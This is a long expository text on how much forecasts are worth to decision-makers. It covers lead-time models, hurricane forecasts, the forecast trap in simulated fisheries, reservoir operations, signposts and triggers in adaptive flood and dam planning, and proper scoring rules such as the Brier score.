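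A 2018 draft of *Prediction* models a decision-maker with a fixed total of forecast precision to divide among lead times. With β = 0.95, the best division puts most of it into forecasts one to four steps ahead, even when knowledge fades so fast that R_m alone would favour the distant future. Lead times beyond ten steps get very little even when α is very large. The best division shifted towards longer lead times when Millner and Heyen made existing knowledge 50 times larger relative to the forecasts, but they regard that case as unrealistic.

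The fixed total is a mathematical device and does not represent the cost of research. Millner and Heyen expect that accounting for this cost would strengthen their conclusion, because better measurements of present conditions often improve short-range forecasts, while long-range forecasts tend to need new science.

Millner and Heyen also chose a cost of moving that favours long-range forecasts. If the cost were proportional to the distance, a gradual change would cost as much as a sudden one, so there would be no reason to start early. If every change cost the same whatever its size, people would move rarely and in large jumps. Millner and Heyen suspect that discounting would then matter most, but they could not solve that version of the model.

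They argue that planners too readily treat uncertainty about the long run as proof of a need for long-range forecasts. Their best example comes from Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance and asked permission to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

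### Hurricane tracks from 1970 to 2015

The 2017 paper, unlike the 2018 draft, applies the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks. Millner and Heyen fitted a trend to the US National Hurricane Center's record of forecast errors for each lead time from 12 to 120 hours, and converted the errors for 1970 and 2015 into precisions. For lead times beyond the centre's longest forecast (72 hours before 2001 and 120 hours since), they assumed an error of 1,276 km, the largest in the record. Where the 1970 data lacked a shorter lead time, they interpolated between the neighbouring ones. They then divided the total gain in value among the lead times, using a method from game theory that averages over every order in which the improvements could have arrived.

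Forecast errors fell at every lead time, with the largest reductions in kilometres at the longest lead times. But for decision-makers with an α of 1 or less, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short lead times. Improvements beyond 48 hours contributed significantly only when α was above about 4. Even then, the large improvements beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the gain.

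Discounting cannot explain this, because 5% a year amounts to almost nothing over five days. The explanation is partly that precision is the inverse of the squared error. For example, cutting an error from 100 km to 50 km adds about 33 times as much precision as cutting one from 700 km to 300 km. The rest is that anyone who receives a five-day forecast will also receive a one-day forecast, which can substitute for it.

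Millner and Heyen ask how much anyone could then gain from better forecasts two to four weeks ahead, which Congress was encouraging at the time. They accept that better seasonal forecasts could help with seasonal decisions such as planting.

The main weakness of the hurricane result is that nobody has measured α for a real relief agency. The model also assumes that people can make any change immediately if they pay for it. A hospital that needs two days to move its patients cannot do this, so even a perfect 12-hour forecast would come too late to help.

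Accuracy can still be valuable despite this result. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, a study of the hurricanes that struck the United States between 2005 and 2022, estimates that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut total costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. It also finds that damage rises significantly when forecasters underestimate a storm. These gains came from better forecasts in the last few days before landfall, which is when the model suggests they would occur.

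### When a warning comes too late

Myers and colleagues (2000), quoted by Millner and Heyen, describe a trade-off in predicting epidemics. Long-range forecasts are vague but leave time to prepare, while early detection of cases gives the place and date but leaves little time to act. A trigger in an adaptive plan must therefore come early enough for the response to be completed before the danger arrives.

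Imagine a city that will need a sea barrier once the sea has risen by 0.50 m. Building it takes 15 years, during which the sea goes on rising. The city must therefore decide no later than the point at which

$$\text{rise so far}=0.50\text{ m}-(\text{rate of rise}\times 15\text{ years})$$

If the sea rises 5 mm a year, it will rise another 0.075 m during the 15 years of construction, so the city has to decide by the time the rise reaches 0.425 m. If it rises 15 mm a year, it will rise another 0.225 m during construction, so the city has to decide by 0.275 m. A city that waited for 0.425 m in the fast case would have only five years to build, and would then spend ten years without enough protection.

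A trigger at 0.275 m is safe at either rate, but at the slow rate the sea will take another 45 years to reach 0.50 m, so the city would start building 30 years early. In general, the number of years early is the response time multiplied by one less than the ratio of the fast rate to the slow rate, here 15 × (3 − 1).

This puts a price on knowing the rate. Suppose the barrier costs 1 billion and the city discounts at 3% a year. Starting 30 years later would cut the cost in today's money to 412 million, so building early in the slow case wastes 588 million. If the two rates are equally likely when the sea reaches 0.275 m, learning the true one is worth half of that, 294 million. (This assumes that the city would otherwise build early as a precaution, which makes sense if ten years without enough protection would cause more than about 840 million in flood damage.)

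To decide when to start, the city needs to know how fast the sea is rising now and whether that rate will hold for the next 15 years, not where the sea will be in a century. Suppose the city measures a rise of 5 mm a year, starts work on the barrier when the sea reaches 0.425 m, and sees the rate jump to 15 mm a year five years later. The sea will pass 0.50 m a little over eight years after work starts, nearly seven years before the barrier is ready. A safe trigger therefore has to allow for the fastest plausible rise over the whole response time, which requires a forecast 15 years ahead.

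Detection also takes time, because sea levels vary from year to year and a change in the trend is slow to show up in tide gauge records. If detection takes five years, the effective response time in the fast case is 20 years, and the trigger drops to 0.20 m.

Preparation has the opposite effect. If the city settles the design, land and permits in advance and needs only seven more years to build, the two triggers become 0.465 m and 0.395 m, and acting on the lower one wastes at most 14 years instead of 30. The city can therefore get some of the benefit of a better forecast by spending money to shorten its response time, which may be easier than improving the forecast.

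Acting early also has a cost when leaders have only days to decide. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes a model by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson that estimates what hurricane forecasts are worth to the people who must order evacuations. Leaders who prepare too early can waste millions, and those who wait too long put lives at risk, so the model includes injuries, the cost of evacuation and the longer-term effects of forecasting errors.

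### When long-range accuracy still matters

In an interview about the work, Millner advised planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". The case for short-range forecasts depends on being able to adjust. The American Economic Association's article with the interview, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives farmers as an exception, since they cannot switch crops halfway through the season. The drained wetland and the Channel Tunnel are also exceptions. Someone who can neither wait nor reverse a decision needs a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the consequences do. Where waiting is possible, as in the town's example, the prospect of good short-range forecasts later may justify holding back now.

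A higher α does not capture the effect of long response times. As α rises, the decision-maker in the model adjusts less and less, and eventually not at all, so forecasts of every kind lose their value. A city with a slow construction industry should instead start sooner. Forecast accuracy matters to it out to the end of the response time. Beyond that, accuracy matters mainly for deciding how high to build, and it matters less for that decision if the foundations can carry a taller barrier later.

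The argument also fails for abrupt change. Short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones only if they become more accurate as the event approaches, and for something like an earthquake they hardly do. This doesn't make the long-range forecast any better. If nobody can predict the event at any range, the remaining choice is whether to protect against it permanently, which is worthwhile if its probability exceeds the cost-loss ratio.

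Millner and Heyen exclude decision-makers whose choices change the future they are trying to forecast. Their model suits a firm, or a small country adapting to a climate that it barely affects, but not the world as a whole deciding how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Decision-makers who do change the future need to know what each of their options would lead to. If the effects take decades to appear, watching and adjusting may reveal a mistake only after it has become expensive to correct, so the case for forecasting far ahead is stronger.

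Millner and Heyen list two other limits. The loss in their model depends only on the distance from the best level, so a barrier a metre too low gives the same loss as one a metre too high, and an error of a given size is equally bad in every state of the world. They call this a symmetric baseline. Where one kind of error is catastrophic, an early warning of it could be worth far more than R_m implies.

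The model also treats each period as independent, so learning about next year reveals nothing about the year after. This assumption makes it possible to value accuracy at a particular lead time, because otherwise every forecast would carry information about every period. But sea levels in different periods are related. Knowing the current rate of sea-level rise was worth 294 million to the city because that rate helps predict the next 15 years, so a good measurement of the present can also be a long-range forecast.

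## Simulations: accuracy, triggers and the results of decisions

The builder's slabs and the city's barrier were simple enough to work out by hand, but most real decisions are not, so researchers simulate them. They write a computer model of the world, give a simulated manager a forecast, let the manager act on it, and add up the results. Then they rerun the decision hundreds or thousands of times, changing only the forecast or the random events. Real decisions can't be rerun this way. For example, nobody can observe how Eurostar would have done if its planners had used a different forecast.

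Because researchers write the simulation, they also know what is true in it. They can measure how accurate a forecast was and how good the decision was, and check whether more accurate forecasts accompany better decisions.

### Two simulated fisheries

In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) asks whether the model that forecasts best also leads to the best decisions. In one simulated fishery, a manager looks after striped bass, which people catch, and cormorants, which people want to conserve. Both eat river herring, which the manager cannot count. The cormorants make up half of the manager's score, and the catches of bass and herring make up a quarter each. The manager sets fixed fishing rates at the start. The simulation has three competing species of herring, but both of the manager's candidate models treat them as one.

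The more accurate model, which has roughly the right food web, correctly forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants far into the future. Yet the fishing rates that looked best under this model earned only 38% of the score available to someone who knew the truth. The other model leaves out the link between bass and herring. It predicted too many bass and too few cormorants, with the actual numbers well outside its predicted range, but the manager who relied on it got almost the highest possible score.

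The accurate model correctly forecast a steady decline under the fishing rates that the manager had chosen because of the model. A manager can check forecasts only against what happens under the chosen policy, so their accuracy there is little evidence that the model would be accurate under other policies. Its likely weakness is the herring, which both predators depend on. The model's figures for herring growth were less accurate than the rest because nobody counts herring.

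Boettiger's other fishery has only one species, so the reason for the result is easier to see. Each year the manager counts the fish and sets a catch limit, aiming for the most valuable catch over the long run. An earlier draft of the paper, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations. In the table, Y is the stock left in the sea after fishing, and the other figures come from the equations, ignoring random variation.

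| | Fast-growth model | Slow-growth model | True process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 2Y(1 − Y/16) | 0.5Y(1 − Y/10) | 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10) |
| Next year's stock if 8 are left | 16 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Next year's stock if 5 are left | 11.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Stock at which growth is fastest | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| True growth at that stock | 1.64 | 0.63 | 1.64 |

The slow-growth model forecasts much better than the other model. Boettiger compared the two over 100 simulated runs of 100 years, with and without fishing, using a proper scoring rule, under which no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. He scored the models only on new observations, so the slow-growth model's advantage did not come from fitting old data too closely.

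But in a fishery like this one, the best policy is very nearly to leave the number of fish at which the stock grows fastest and catch the surplus each year, so the manager doesn't need to predict next year's stock. The fast-growth model's forecasts of the stock are far off, but it has growth peaking at exactly the right number. A manager who uses it leaves 8 and catches about 1.64 a year, while one who uses the slow-growth model leaves 5 and catches about 0.63.

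### When learning lowers returns

Boettiger then had the manager start 99% sure of the fast-growth model and update that belief each year by comparing both models' forecasts with the count. With 8 fish left in the sea, the fast-growth model predicted 16 the next year, but fewer than 10 were counted. After that one year, the manager remained almost certain of the slow-growth model, fished the stock down and kept it down.

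A manager who ignored the evidence did better than one who learned from it. Boettiger reports the result of learning as "-58%" relative to using the fast-growth model alone, and as "-32%" when the manager chose among 42 models covering a wide range of growth curves. The wording is ambiguous, but these are most likely losses of 58% and 32%, because fishing costs nothing in the draft's version and a catch cannot be worth less than zero. The draft of *The Forecast Trap* puts the two-model result at 31% of the fast-growth model's value, which would be a loss of 69%. The equations in the table also suggest a loss, since a catch of 0.63 instead of 1.64 is 62% lower.

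This does not contradict I. J. Good's proof that free information never hurts on average, because the proof requires the decision-maker's probabilities to be right. Here the true growth curve is not among the candidates, even when there are 42. Learning therefore leads the manager to whichever candidate forecasts best, and its peak may be in the wrong place. According to the draft, the trap can arise when the true model is missing from the set and some other model leads to the best policy. A curve-fitting method flexible enough to represent the true curve would avoid the trap, given enough data, but Boettiger doubts that any method is flexible enough for a real ecosystem.

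Boettiger argues that a manager caught in the trap can't detect it, because stock sizes and catches keep matching the forecasts. With the draft's numbers, that is true of any single year. When 5 fish are left, the slow-growth model predicts 6.3 the next year, give or take about 15%, and the usual result of 5.6 falls within that range. But the model predicts a surplus of 1.25 and the actual surplus is 0.63, so a manager who averaged ten years of catches would find that they were half the forecast. A manager who checks whether each result is within the error bars is more likely to fall into the trap than one who checks whether the errors are all in the same direction.

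The fishery result also depends a good deal on how the example was designed. A manager would have had no reason to trust the fast-growth model in advance, and continuing to use a different model that forecast badly would usually have led to poor results. Boettiger accepts that no set of examples can show how common the trap is, but he expects it to be more common where systems are complex and partly unobserved and where managers can take only a few kinds of action.

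He suggests several remedies. The manager could cut the catch as an experiment, though he adds that experimenting is not always a good idea. The true surplus is half what the slow-growth model predicts at a stock of 5 and twice what it predicts at a stock of 8, so the model clearly has the wrong shape. The manager could also look for a policy that does acceptably under many models, or follow a rule that needs no forecasts, such as catching slightly more after a year when the stock rose and slightly less after a year when it fell. That rule is never the best, but it works for a wide range of growth curves with a single peak.

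### Reservoirs that need a forecast only in a drought

Besides measuring the wrong feature of a forecast, as in the fishery, a score can measure the right feature at the wrong times. In *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations*, Turner, Bennett and colleagues (2017) simulated different ways of running reservoirs, using the recorded inflows to four Australian reservoirs between 1982 and 2010.

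The baseline was a set of control rules, a table that gives the amount to release for each month and water level. The alternative used a forecast of the next 12 months' inflow. Each month a computer used a new forecast to find the best sequence of releases, and the operator carried out only the first. Some operators had to keep the water at 75% of capacity, as a dam might for flood control or hydropower. Others had to supply a constant demand, with a penalty that rose with the square of any shortfall. One month that is 40% short counts as much as 16 months that are 10% short, so small cuts early in a drought are worth making to avoid a severe cut later.

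For each river, Turner and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial forecasts with errors from 0 (perfect) up to 1 on a scale of their own. This table shows how much some of them saved compared with the control rules:

| Reservoir and forecast error | Saving when holding a water level | Saving when meeting demand |
|---|---|---|
| Burrinjuck, error 0.2 | 24% to 26% | −5% to 40% |
| Serpentine, error 0.3 | 5% to 15% | −50% to 50% |

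More accurate forecasts were generally more valuable to operators who had to hold a level. For operators who had to meet demand, forecasts with the same average error could differ greatly in value, and some did more harm than good.

The stored water explains the difference. An operator holding a reservoir at a set level must adjust the release every month, so every month's forecast matters, and good and bad months average out. When the goal is to meet demand and the reservoir is well filled, the operator releases the same amount whatever the forecast. The forecast starts to matter only when the reservoir is so low that the operator considers cutting supply. In these simulations that happened mostly during the Millennium Drought of about 2001 to 2009, so a forecast's value depended on how it performed in a few stretches of a 29-year record. Upper Yarra, which had the least storage relative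 to its inflow, needed more frequent decisions, and there the forecasts could be about twice as inaccurate before they began to do harm.

Accuracy still matters to a water supplier. Perfect forecasts cut costs by 40–60% for operators meeting demand, but by only 20–40% for those holding a water level. Operators holding a level could usually return to their target within a month or two, so they had no use for the rest of the year's forecast.

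Turner and colleagues then tried a real forecasting system on 32 invented reservoirs, eight on each river, all designed to meet demand in 95% of months. Forecasts improved on the control rules in 25 of them. (Turner and colleagues left one reservoir out because the record ended too soon to judge it.) Two reservoirs on the Serpentine, which received the same forecasts, show how much depended on timing. With demand at 50% of average inflow, the forecasts led the operator to cut supply from the middle of 2009, which kept the reservoir from running dry. With demand at 80%, the forecasts did harm. The reservoir was badly depleted for years, so more of the forecasts mattered, including one in late 2008 that led the operator to release too much.

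Nobody can know in advance whether a forecast will be good in the next drought, so Turner and colleagues recommend checking how consistent its accuracy has been by scoring it over many short periods of the past. In single years, the real forecasting system was not reliably better than the long-run average at any of the four sites. It was reliably better at two sites over three-year periods, and at the other two only over five-year periods. Turner and colleagues think this inconsistency may be why water managers are reluctant to use seasonal forecasts. A manager may face only a few severe droughts in a career, too few to count on benefiting from a forecast that is good on average, and one public failure could end that career.

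These results probably understate how useful forecasts can be, because the simulated operators used only a single predicted inflow for each month. They ignored the range of possible inflows around it, which would have warned them of a small chance of disaster.

### From tipping point to next step

The people running these reservoirs could correct a mistake within months, but a government needs decades to raise its sea defences. An adaptive plan for such a case depends on a reliable alarm, which simulation can test before anyone relies on it.

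*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes the most developed version of the idea, dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners assume that every measure will eventually fail. They work out the conditions under which the current measure would no longer meet its objective, which they call its tipping point. They then list the measures that could replace it, and those that could replace them in turn. The result resembles a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where planners can change to another.

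As with the city's sea barrier, planners find the last moment for a decision by subtracting the next measure's response time (which Haasnoot and colleagues call its lead time) from the date of each tipping point. Some measures take less time because they build on earlier ones, so the last moment differs between lines of the map.

Haasnoot and colleagues want a signpost to be measurable, to give a timely signal, and to produce few false alarms and miss few real changes. It must also convince those who have to act and fit the way their institutions make decisions. These requirements conflict. Sea level is close to the cause of flooding and changes fairly smoothly, so it gives an early and clear signal. Voters and ministers care about flood damage, but it depends on many factors and on rare events, so a trend in it takes much longer to show.

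Researchers tested several signposts for the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's plan to protect the country from floods and drought. They generated many artificial weather and river records, some for today's climate and some for a scenario in which the world warms by 4°C by 2100. For each simulated year, they checked whether a statistical test could tell the changing climate from natural variation. Sea level gave a signal between 2018 and 2035 on average. In half of the records, a measure of summer rainfall shortage gave one between about 2025 and 2035, and average summer river flow did so between about 2035 and 2045.

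The river case shows why planners may need to monitor a substitute for the thing that worries them. Extreme winter flows threaten the dikes, but they are so rare that a trend in them is very hard to detect in time. The same climate scenario has both lower summer flows and higher winter peaks, so a fall in the summer average can serve as a warning about the peaks. This works only as long as the two changes occur together, as the scenario predicts, and that prediction could be wrong.

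Even with this stand-in, the warning comes late. Haasnoot and colleagues mention flood works that take 20 to 30 years. If planners waited for a signal between 2035 and 2045 before starting such works, the works would be ready between 2055 and 2075. Whether that is soon enough depends on where the tipping point lies.

The test's significance level sets the balance between false alarms and delay. At 5%, natural variation alone would set off a false alarm in one test out of 20, and a planner who repeats the test every year and acts on the first alarm is more likely than that to act on a false one. A stricter level reduces false alarms but means waiting longer. Haasnoot and colleagues propose grading signals as strong below 5%, moderate up to 15% and weak up to 25%. A weak signal is enough to start research and preparation, which cost little and shorten the response time, while building waits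 for a stronger one. They also accept that some measures take so long, and failure would be so damaging, that planners should decide without waiting for any signal.

### Choosing what to watch

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, tested signposts on a hypothetical plan for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The plan starts in 1985 with levees that hold back the Niger River up to a flow of 2,000 cubic metres a second. The city accepts one flood every 25 years on average. If floods become more frequent, it will raise the levees to hold back 2,700 cubic metres a second.

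The risk can rise because the typical flood gets bigger or because floods vary more from year to year. The 15-year average of each year's highest flow tracks the typical flood well and with little noise, but it barely responds to a change in variability. The highest flow in 25 years responds to both changes, but it is very noisy because it depends on a single extreme year. Raso and colleagues conclude that the 25-year maximum would be enough on its own, since the city would raise the levees whichever of the two had changed.

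Raso and colleagues then applied both signposts to the actual record up to 2013. The 15-year average began to rise in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible trigger values in 2012. The 25-year maximum stayed below its lowest trigger value until 2010 and was clearly above the trigger by 2012. The need for higher levees therefore became evident 27 years into the plan, and 15 years after the first signpost began to rise. Raso and colleagues count this as a success because both signposts detected the change, but the city would still have had to build the levees and might have flooded in the meantime. They warn that evidence of change can emerge more slowly than planners expect, and that a plan can rely on an ability to adapt that won't exist in practice.

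Planners can also monitor the wrong conditions. *Identifying decision-relevant uncertainties for dynamic adaptive forest management under climate change* (Radke, Keller and colleagues, 2020) simulated a standard way of managing beech forests in south-west Germany under a large sample of changing conditions. Uncertainty about economic conditions affected the results more than uncertainty about the climate, so a plan with only climate signposts would have missed the greater threat. Besides economic indicators, the most promising signpost was how much wood the stand had already grown, which reflects both the climate and any error in the growth model. Foresters already measure this in their regular inventories, so they would get the signal when they are making their plans anyway.

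### The price of false alarms on a Dutch dike

Choosing the level at which a signpost becomes a trigger means choosing between two kinds of mistake. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, worked this out for the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam that separates the Wadden Sea from Lake IJssel in the Netherlands. By law, it should fail no more than once in 10,000 years. In the paper's plan, the Dutch renovate the dam and decide around 2050 whether to change it again. If the risk has risen to one failure in 5,000 years, they raise the dam. If the risk has fallen to one in 12,000, they remove part of it and make more room for nature.

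Two things could raise the risk, a faster rise in sea level and stronger storm surges. The team simulated readings from each signpost under present conditions and at each tipping point, then counted how often every possible trigger would lead to needless work or to a missed change. This is what they found:

| Signpost | Change to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of sea-level rise over 10 years | Faster sea-level rise | Detects it with very little uncertainty |
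| Rate of sea-level rise over 10 years | Stronger storm surges | Can hardly tell it from present conditions |
| Average of yearly highest water levels over 20 years | Either of these | Some triggers keep both kinds of mistake rare |
| Average of yearly highest water levels over 20 years | Risk down to 1 in 12,000 | No trigger keeps both kinds of mistake rare |

The obvious signpost for a sea dam would therefore miss half of the danger. The average of the yearly highest levels did better, and the total cost of mistakes was lowest when the trigger was between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which change was under way. But the same signpost could not support the decision to make the dam smaller, probably because one failure in 12,000 years is so close to the standard of one in 10,000. Adding readings from four neighbouring stations made the signpost more accurate, though a real risk of error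 remained. The calculation also somewhat overstates this improvement because it treats the stations as independent, when one storm can raise the water at all of them.

When no trigger keeps both mistakes rare, Raso and colleagues advise building something that will cope either way and giving up on adaptation for that decision, at least until someone finds a better signpost. This limits the case for adaptive plans, because watching and waiting is better than building for the worst only if monitoring gives a reliable signal.

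Their method for finding the cheapest trigger adds the expected cost of acting needlessly to the expected cost of acting too late, which implicitly gives equal weight to a future in which conditions have changed and one in which they have not. Suppose, as in one of their illustrations, that work on a dike costs $1 million and that failing to do it when it is needed costs $2 million. A sensitive trigger leads to needless work in 10% of unchanged futures and misses 20% of real changes, while a strict one leads to needless work in 1% and misses 50%.

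If the chance of a change is 50%, mistakes cost an average of $250,000 with the sensitive trigger and $505,000 with the strict one. If the chance is 10%, they cost $130,000 with the sensitive trigger and $109,000 with the strict one. The strict trigger is cheaper whenever the chance is below about 13%. So planners who adopt triggers because nobody can agree on the odds of a change still need a rough estimate of them. In this example the sensitive trigger is the robust choice, because it saves $255,000 when the chance is 50% and costs only $21,000 more when it is 10%.

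### A dam that can grow

The Dutch study takes the adaptive plan as given and tests whether its warning signal works. *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* (Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek, 2019) examines whether flexibility is worth paying for, using a proposed dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models consistently project that the region will get warmer but differ on whether it will get wetter or drier. A small dam, holding 80 million cubic metres, would cost $76.5 million, and a large one, holding 120 million, would cost $99.2 million. The flexible option is a small dam designed so that engineers can raise it later. Building and then raising it costs more in total than building the large dam at once.

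The value of being able to raise the dam depends on what planners will know when they decide whether to raise it. To estimate that value, Fletcher and colleagues divided the century into 20-year periods and listed the changes in temperature and rainfall that planners might observe in each. For each possible change, they calculated how much more weight to give the climate models that had predicted it. A wet 20 years, for example, makes a wet future more likely. They then worked backwards from 2100 to find the best decision in every climate planners might face, taking into account what planners could still learn.

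The result is a set of triggers in terms of temperature and rainfall. If the first period is hot and dry enough, planners should build the large dam immediately. Otherwise they should build the flexible one and raise it only if the climate becomes dry enough. The trigger moves over time. By the middle of the century planners know more, and they should raise the dam in conditions that would not have justified it earlier. Towards the end they should be more reluctant again, because the simulation stops in 2100 and leaves little time for the extra capacity to pay off. (That last effect comes from the simulation, as a real dam would not stop being useful in 2100.)

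In 1,000 simulated climates, with future costs discounted at 3% a year, planners chose the flexible dam 90% of the time. In about 90% of those cases they never raised it. The small dam cost less than the large one in about 70% of the climates but led to severe water shortages in many of the others. The flexible dam did about as well as the small one in climates where the small one did well, and it avoided much of the damage from shortages.

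Fletcher and colleagues also compared the dams in a dry, a moderate and a wet climate, without assigning probabilities to the climates. The largest regret was $77 million for the small dam, in the dry climate, and $19 million for the large dam, in the wet climate. The flexible dam's largest regret was $4 million, in the dry climate, where building the large dam at the start would have been slightly cheaper.

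This result strongly favors flexibility, but it depends on the discount rate. When Fletcher and colleagues gave future costs the same weight as present ones, planners chose the large dam in 80% of the simulations, because 50% more capacity for 30% more money is a bargain even if the city may never need it. When they added a desalination plant to meet a higher demand, the flexible plant was the best option more than 80% of the time even without discounting, because a larger plant saves much less per unit of water than a larger dam does.

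The study supports the claim that forecasts are most valuable when they prompt people to reopen a decision. The planners in the simulation don't need to know in 2020 how much rain will fall in 2090, but they do rely on long-range climate models to decide whether flexibility is worth having, and then to interpret what they observe. They need a model, for example, to treat 20 dry years as evidence about the next 20.

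### Futures that nobody put in

A figure such as 90% of 1,000 climates is a share of the futures that Fletcher and colleagues generated, all from the same 21 runs of climate models and a single scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions. Running 10,000 climates would make the figure more precise but wouldn't add any new kind of future. Fletcher and colleagues also assume, as they point out, that the climate models won't change. Someone who repeated the exercise in 40 years with a broader set of models might see estimates shift by more than their method allows.

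The other simulations have similar limits. In the Afsluitdijk study, storm surges can become higher overall, but the pattern of extremes around that level stays the same. The Australian reservoirs face only the droughts that occurred between 1982 and 2010. Simulated planners also act as soon as a trigger is reached, while real planners may argue about it for years. Boettiger's fisheries simulation is unusual because he deliberately left the true model out of the set his managers could use, and they made poor decisions. Even so, the true model was one he had thought of and could write down.

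A simulation includes only the futures that somebody thought to list, which matters most for the claim that forecasting and scenario work reduce surprise. A simulation of the Channel Tunnel would have included a price war with the ferries only if somebody had suggested one, and cheap flights to Prague only if somebody had imagined budget airlines. Simulation can show which of the listed futures would do harm and whether a given signpost would reveal them in time, but it cannot estimate how often what actually happens will be missing from the list.

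Haasnoot and colleagues compare a monitoring system built around one plan to binoculars, which show a known object in detail. They recommend also scanning the whole horizon, as a radar does, for developments that people can imagine but cannot yet measure. For the Niger, Raso and colleagues suggest keeping one or two more signposts than the plan strictly needs. If the extra readings fit none of the futures that the planners considered, the planners have reason to reconsider the whole plan, including its triggers.

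## Past forecasts scored by the decisions they serve

Anyone with an archive of real forecasts can check them against what happened, including events that no modeller would have thought to simulate. But an archive may contain only one disaster, and a forecaster's average score over many years is a poor measure of how much the forecasts helped during that disaster.

### Proper scoring rules

The usual score for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (p − y)². A forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average penalty over all forecasts, so lower is better.

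Squaring may look arbitrary, but the plain difference between p and y would encourage forecasters to misreport. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%. With the plain difference as the penalty, saying 30% costs 0.42 on average and saying 0% costs only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by pretending to be sure of a dry day. With the square, saying 30% costs 0.21 on average, while saying 0% still costs 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes q and says p expects a penalty of

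$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first part disappears when p equals q, and the second part is uncertainty that the forecaster can't avoid. An honest forecast therefore gets the best score on average, which makes the Brier score proper.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the two most popular proper scoring rules for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or inflation. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so ruling out something that then happens brings an infinite penalty. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the forecast chances that the quantity falls below each possible threshold (a temperature below 1 degree, below 2 degrees, and so on).

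### The users inside a Brier score

The Brier score also has a meaning in terms of money. Imagine a user who protects whenever the forecast probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio, c, and count money in units of the loss. Compared with someone who has a perfect forecast, this user wastes c on every false alarm. Each miss costs them an extra 1 − c, because they bear the whole loss when they could have paid c to avoid it. Adding up these penalties over one user for every ratio from 0 to 1, and doubling the total, gives the Brier penalty:

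$$(p-y)^2=2\int_0^1 \text{penalty}_c(p,y)\,dc$$

If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a ratio c below p has protected unnecessarily, and their penalties of c add up to p²/2. If it does happen, everyone with a ratio of p or more has gone unprotected, and their penalties of 1 − c add up to (1 − p)²/2. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces this result to a paper from 1966 and to the statistician Mark Schervish's paper from 1989.

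The Brier score therefore gives a user who would pay 90 to avoid a loss of 100 exactly as much weight as one who would pay 5. To see what this can hide, suppose there are 100 periods and one disaster. Forecaster A says 1% every time. Forecaster B says 20% in ten periods, including the one with the disaster, and 0% in the rest. A's penalties add up to 0.99 and B's to 1.00, so their Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100, and A is very slightly better. Here is what five users, each facing a loss of 100, would pay in total:

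| Cost of protecting once | Total paid with A | Total paid with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 150 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 |

B is better for everyone with a ratio below 0.1 and worse for everyone with a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2. The gains and losses almost cancel out in the average.

B overstated the risk in the ten periods marked 20%, since only one of them had a disaster. If B had said 10% in those periods, its Brier score would have been 0.0090, and no user would have done worse with B than with A. Users can make this correction themselves when a forecaster has a long record, but after one disaster nobody can tell whether 10% or 20% was right.

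Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting the average penalty for each ratio, in what they call a Murphy diagram, instead of adding the penalties up. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. This happens when one forecaster knows everything the other knows and both use their knowledge perfectly, but Ehm and colleagues accept that real forecasts are rarely that good. When the curves cross, as A's and B's do at 0.1, the ranking depends on who is using the forecasts.

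Other proper scores for yes-or-no events weight users differently. The logarithmic score, for example, weights a user with ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts far more weight on users with ratios near 0 or 1. Those near 0 suffer most if a disaster occurs in a period that B marked 0%.

### Weather forecasts, user by user

*Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) estimates what past ensemble forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, were worth to users with different cost-loss ratios. Probabilities from the ensemble were worth more than a single forecast from the same model, and for many users more than a single forecast made closer to the event. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 50 runs made a fairly small difference on standard measures of skill but brought substantial benefits to a range of users.

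Richardson's later seminar paper, *Predictability and economic value*, gives an example that helps explain the discrepancy. The event was more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, forecast five days ahead, and it happened in about 2% of cases. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 0 means no better than quoting the long-run frequency and 1 means perfect. But the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. The score measures the total saving for users spread evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1, and nearly all of the value went to users with ratios close to 0.

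Real users also seem to be concentrated at low ratios. Richardson collects the few published estimates: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. With a single yes-or-no forecast of more than 1 millimetre of rain, users with a ratio of about 0.3 could get 40% of the perfect forecast's value, while those below 0.2, the range that includes all of these trades, got nothing.

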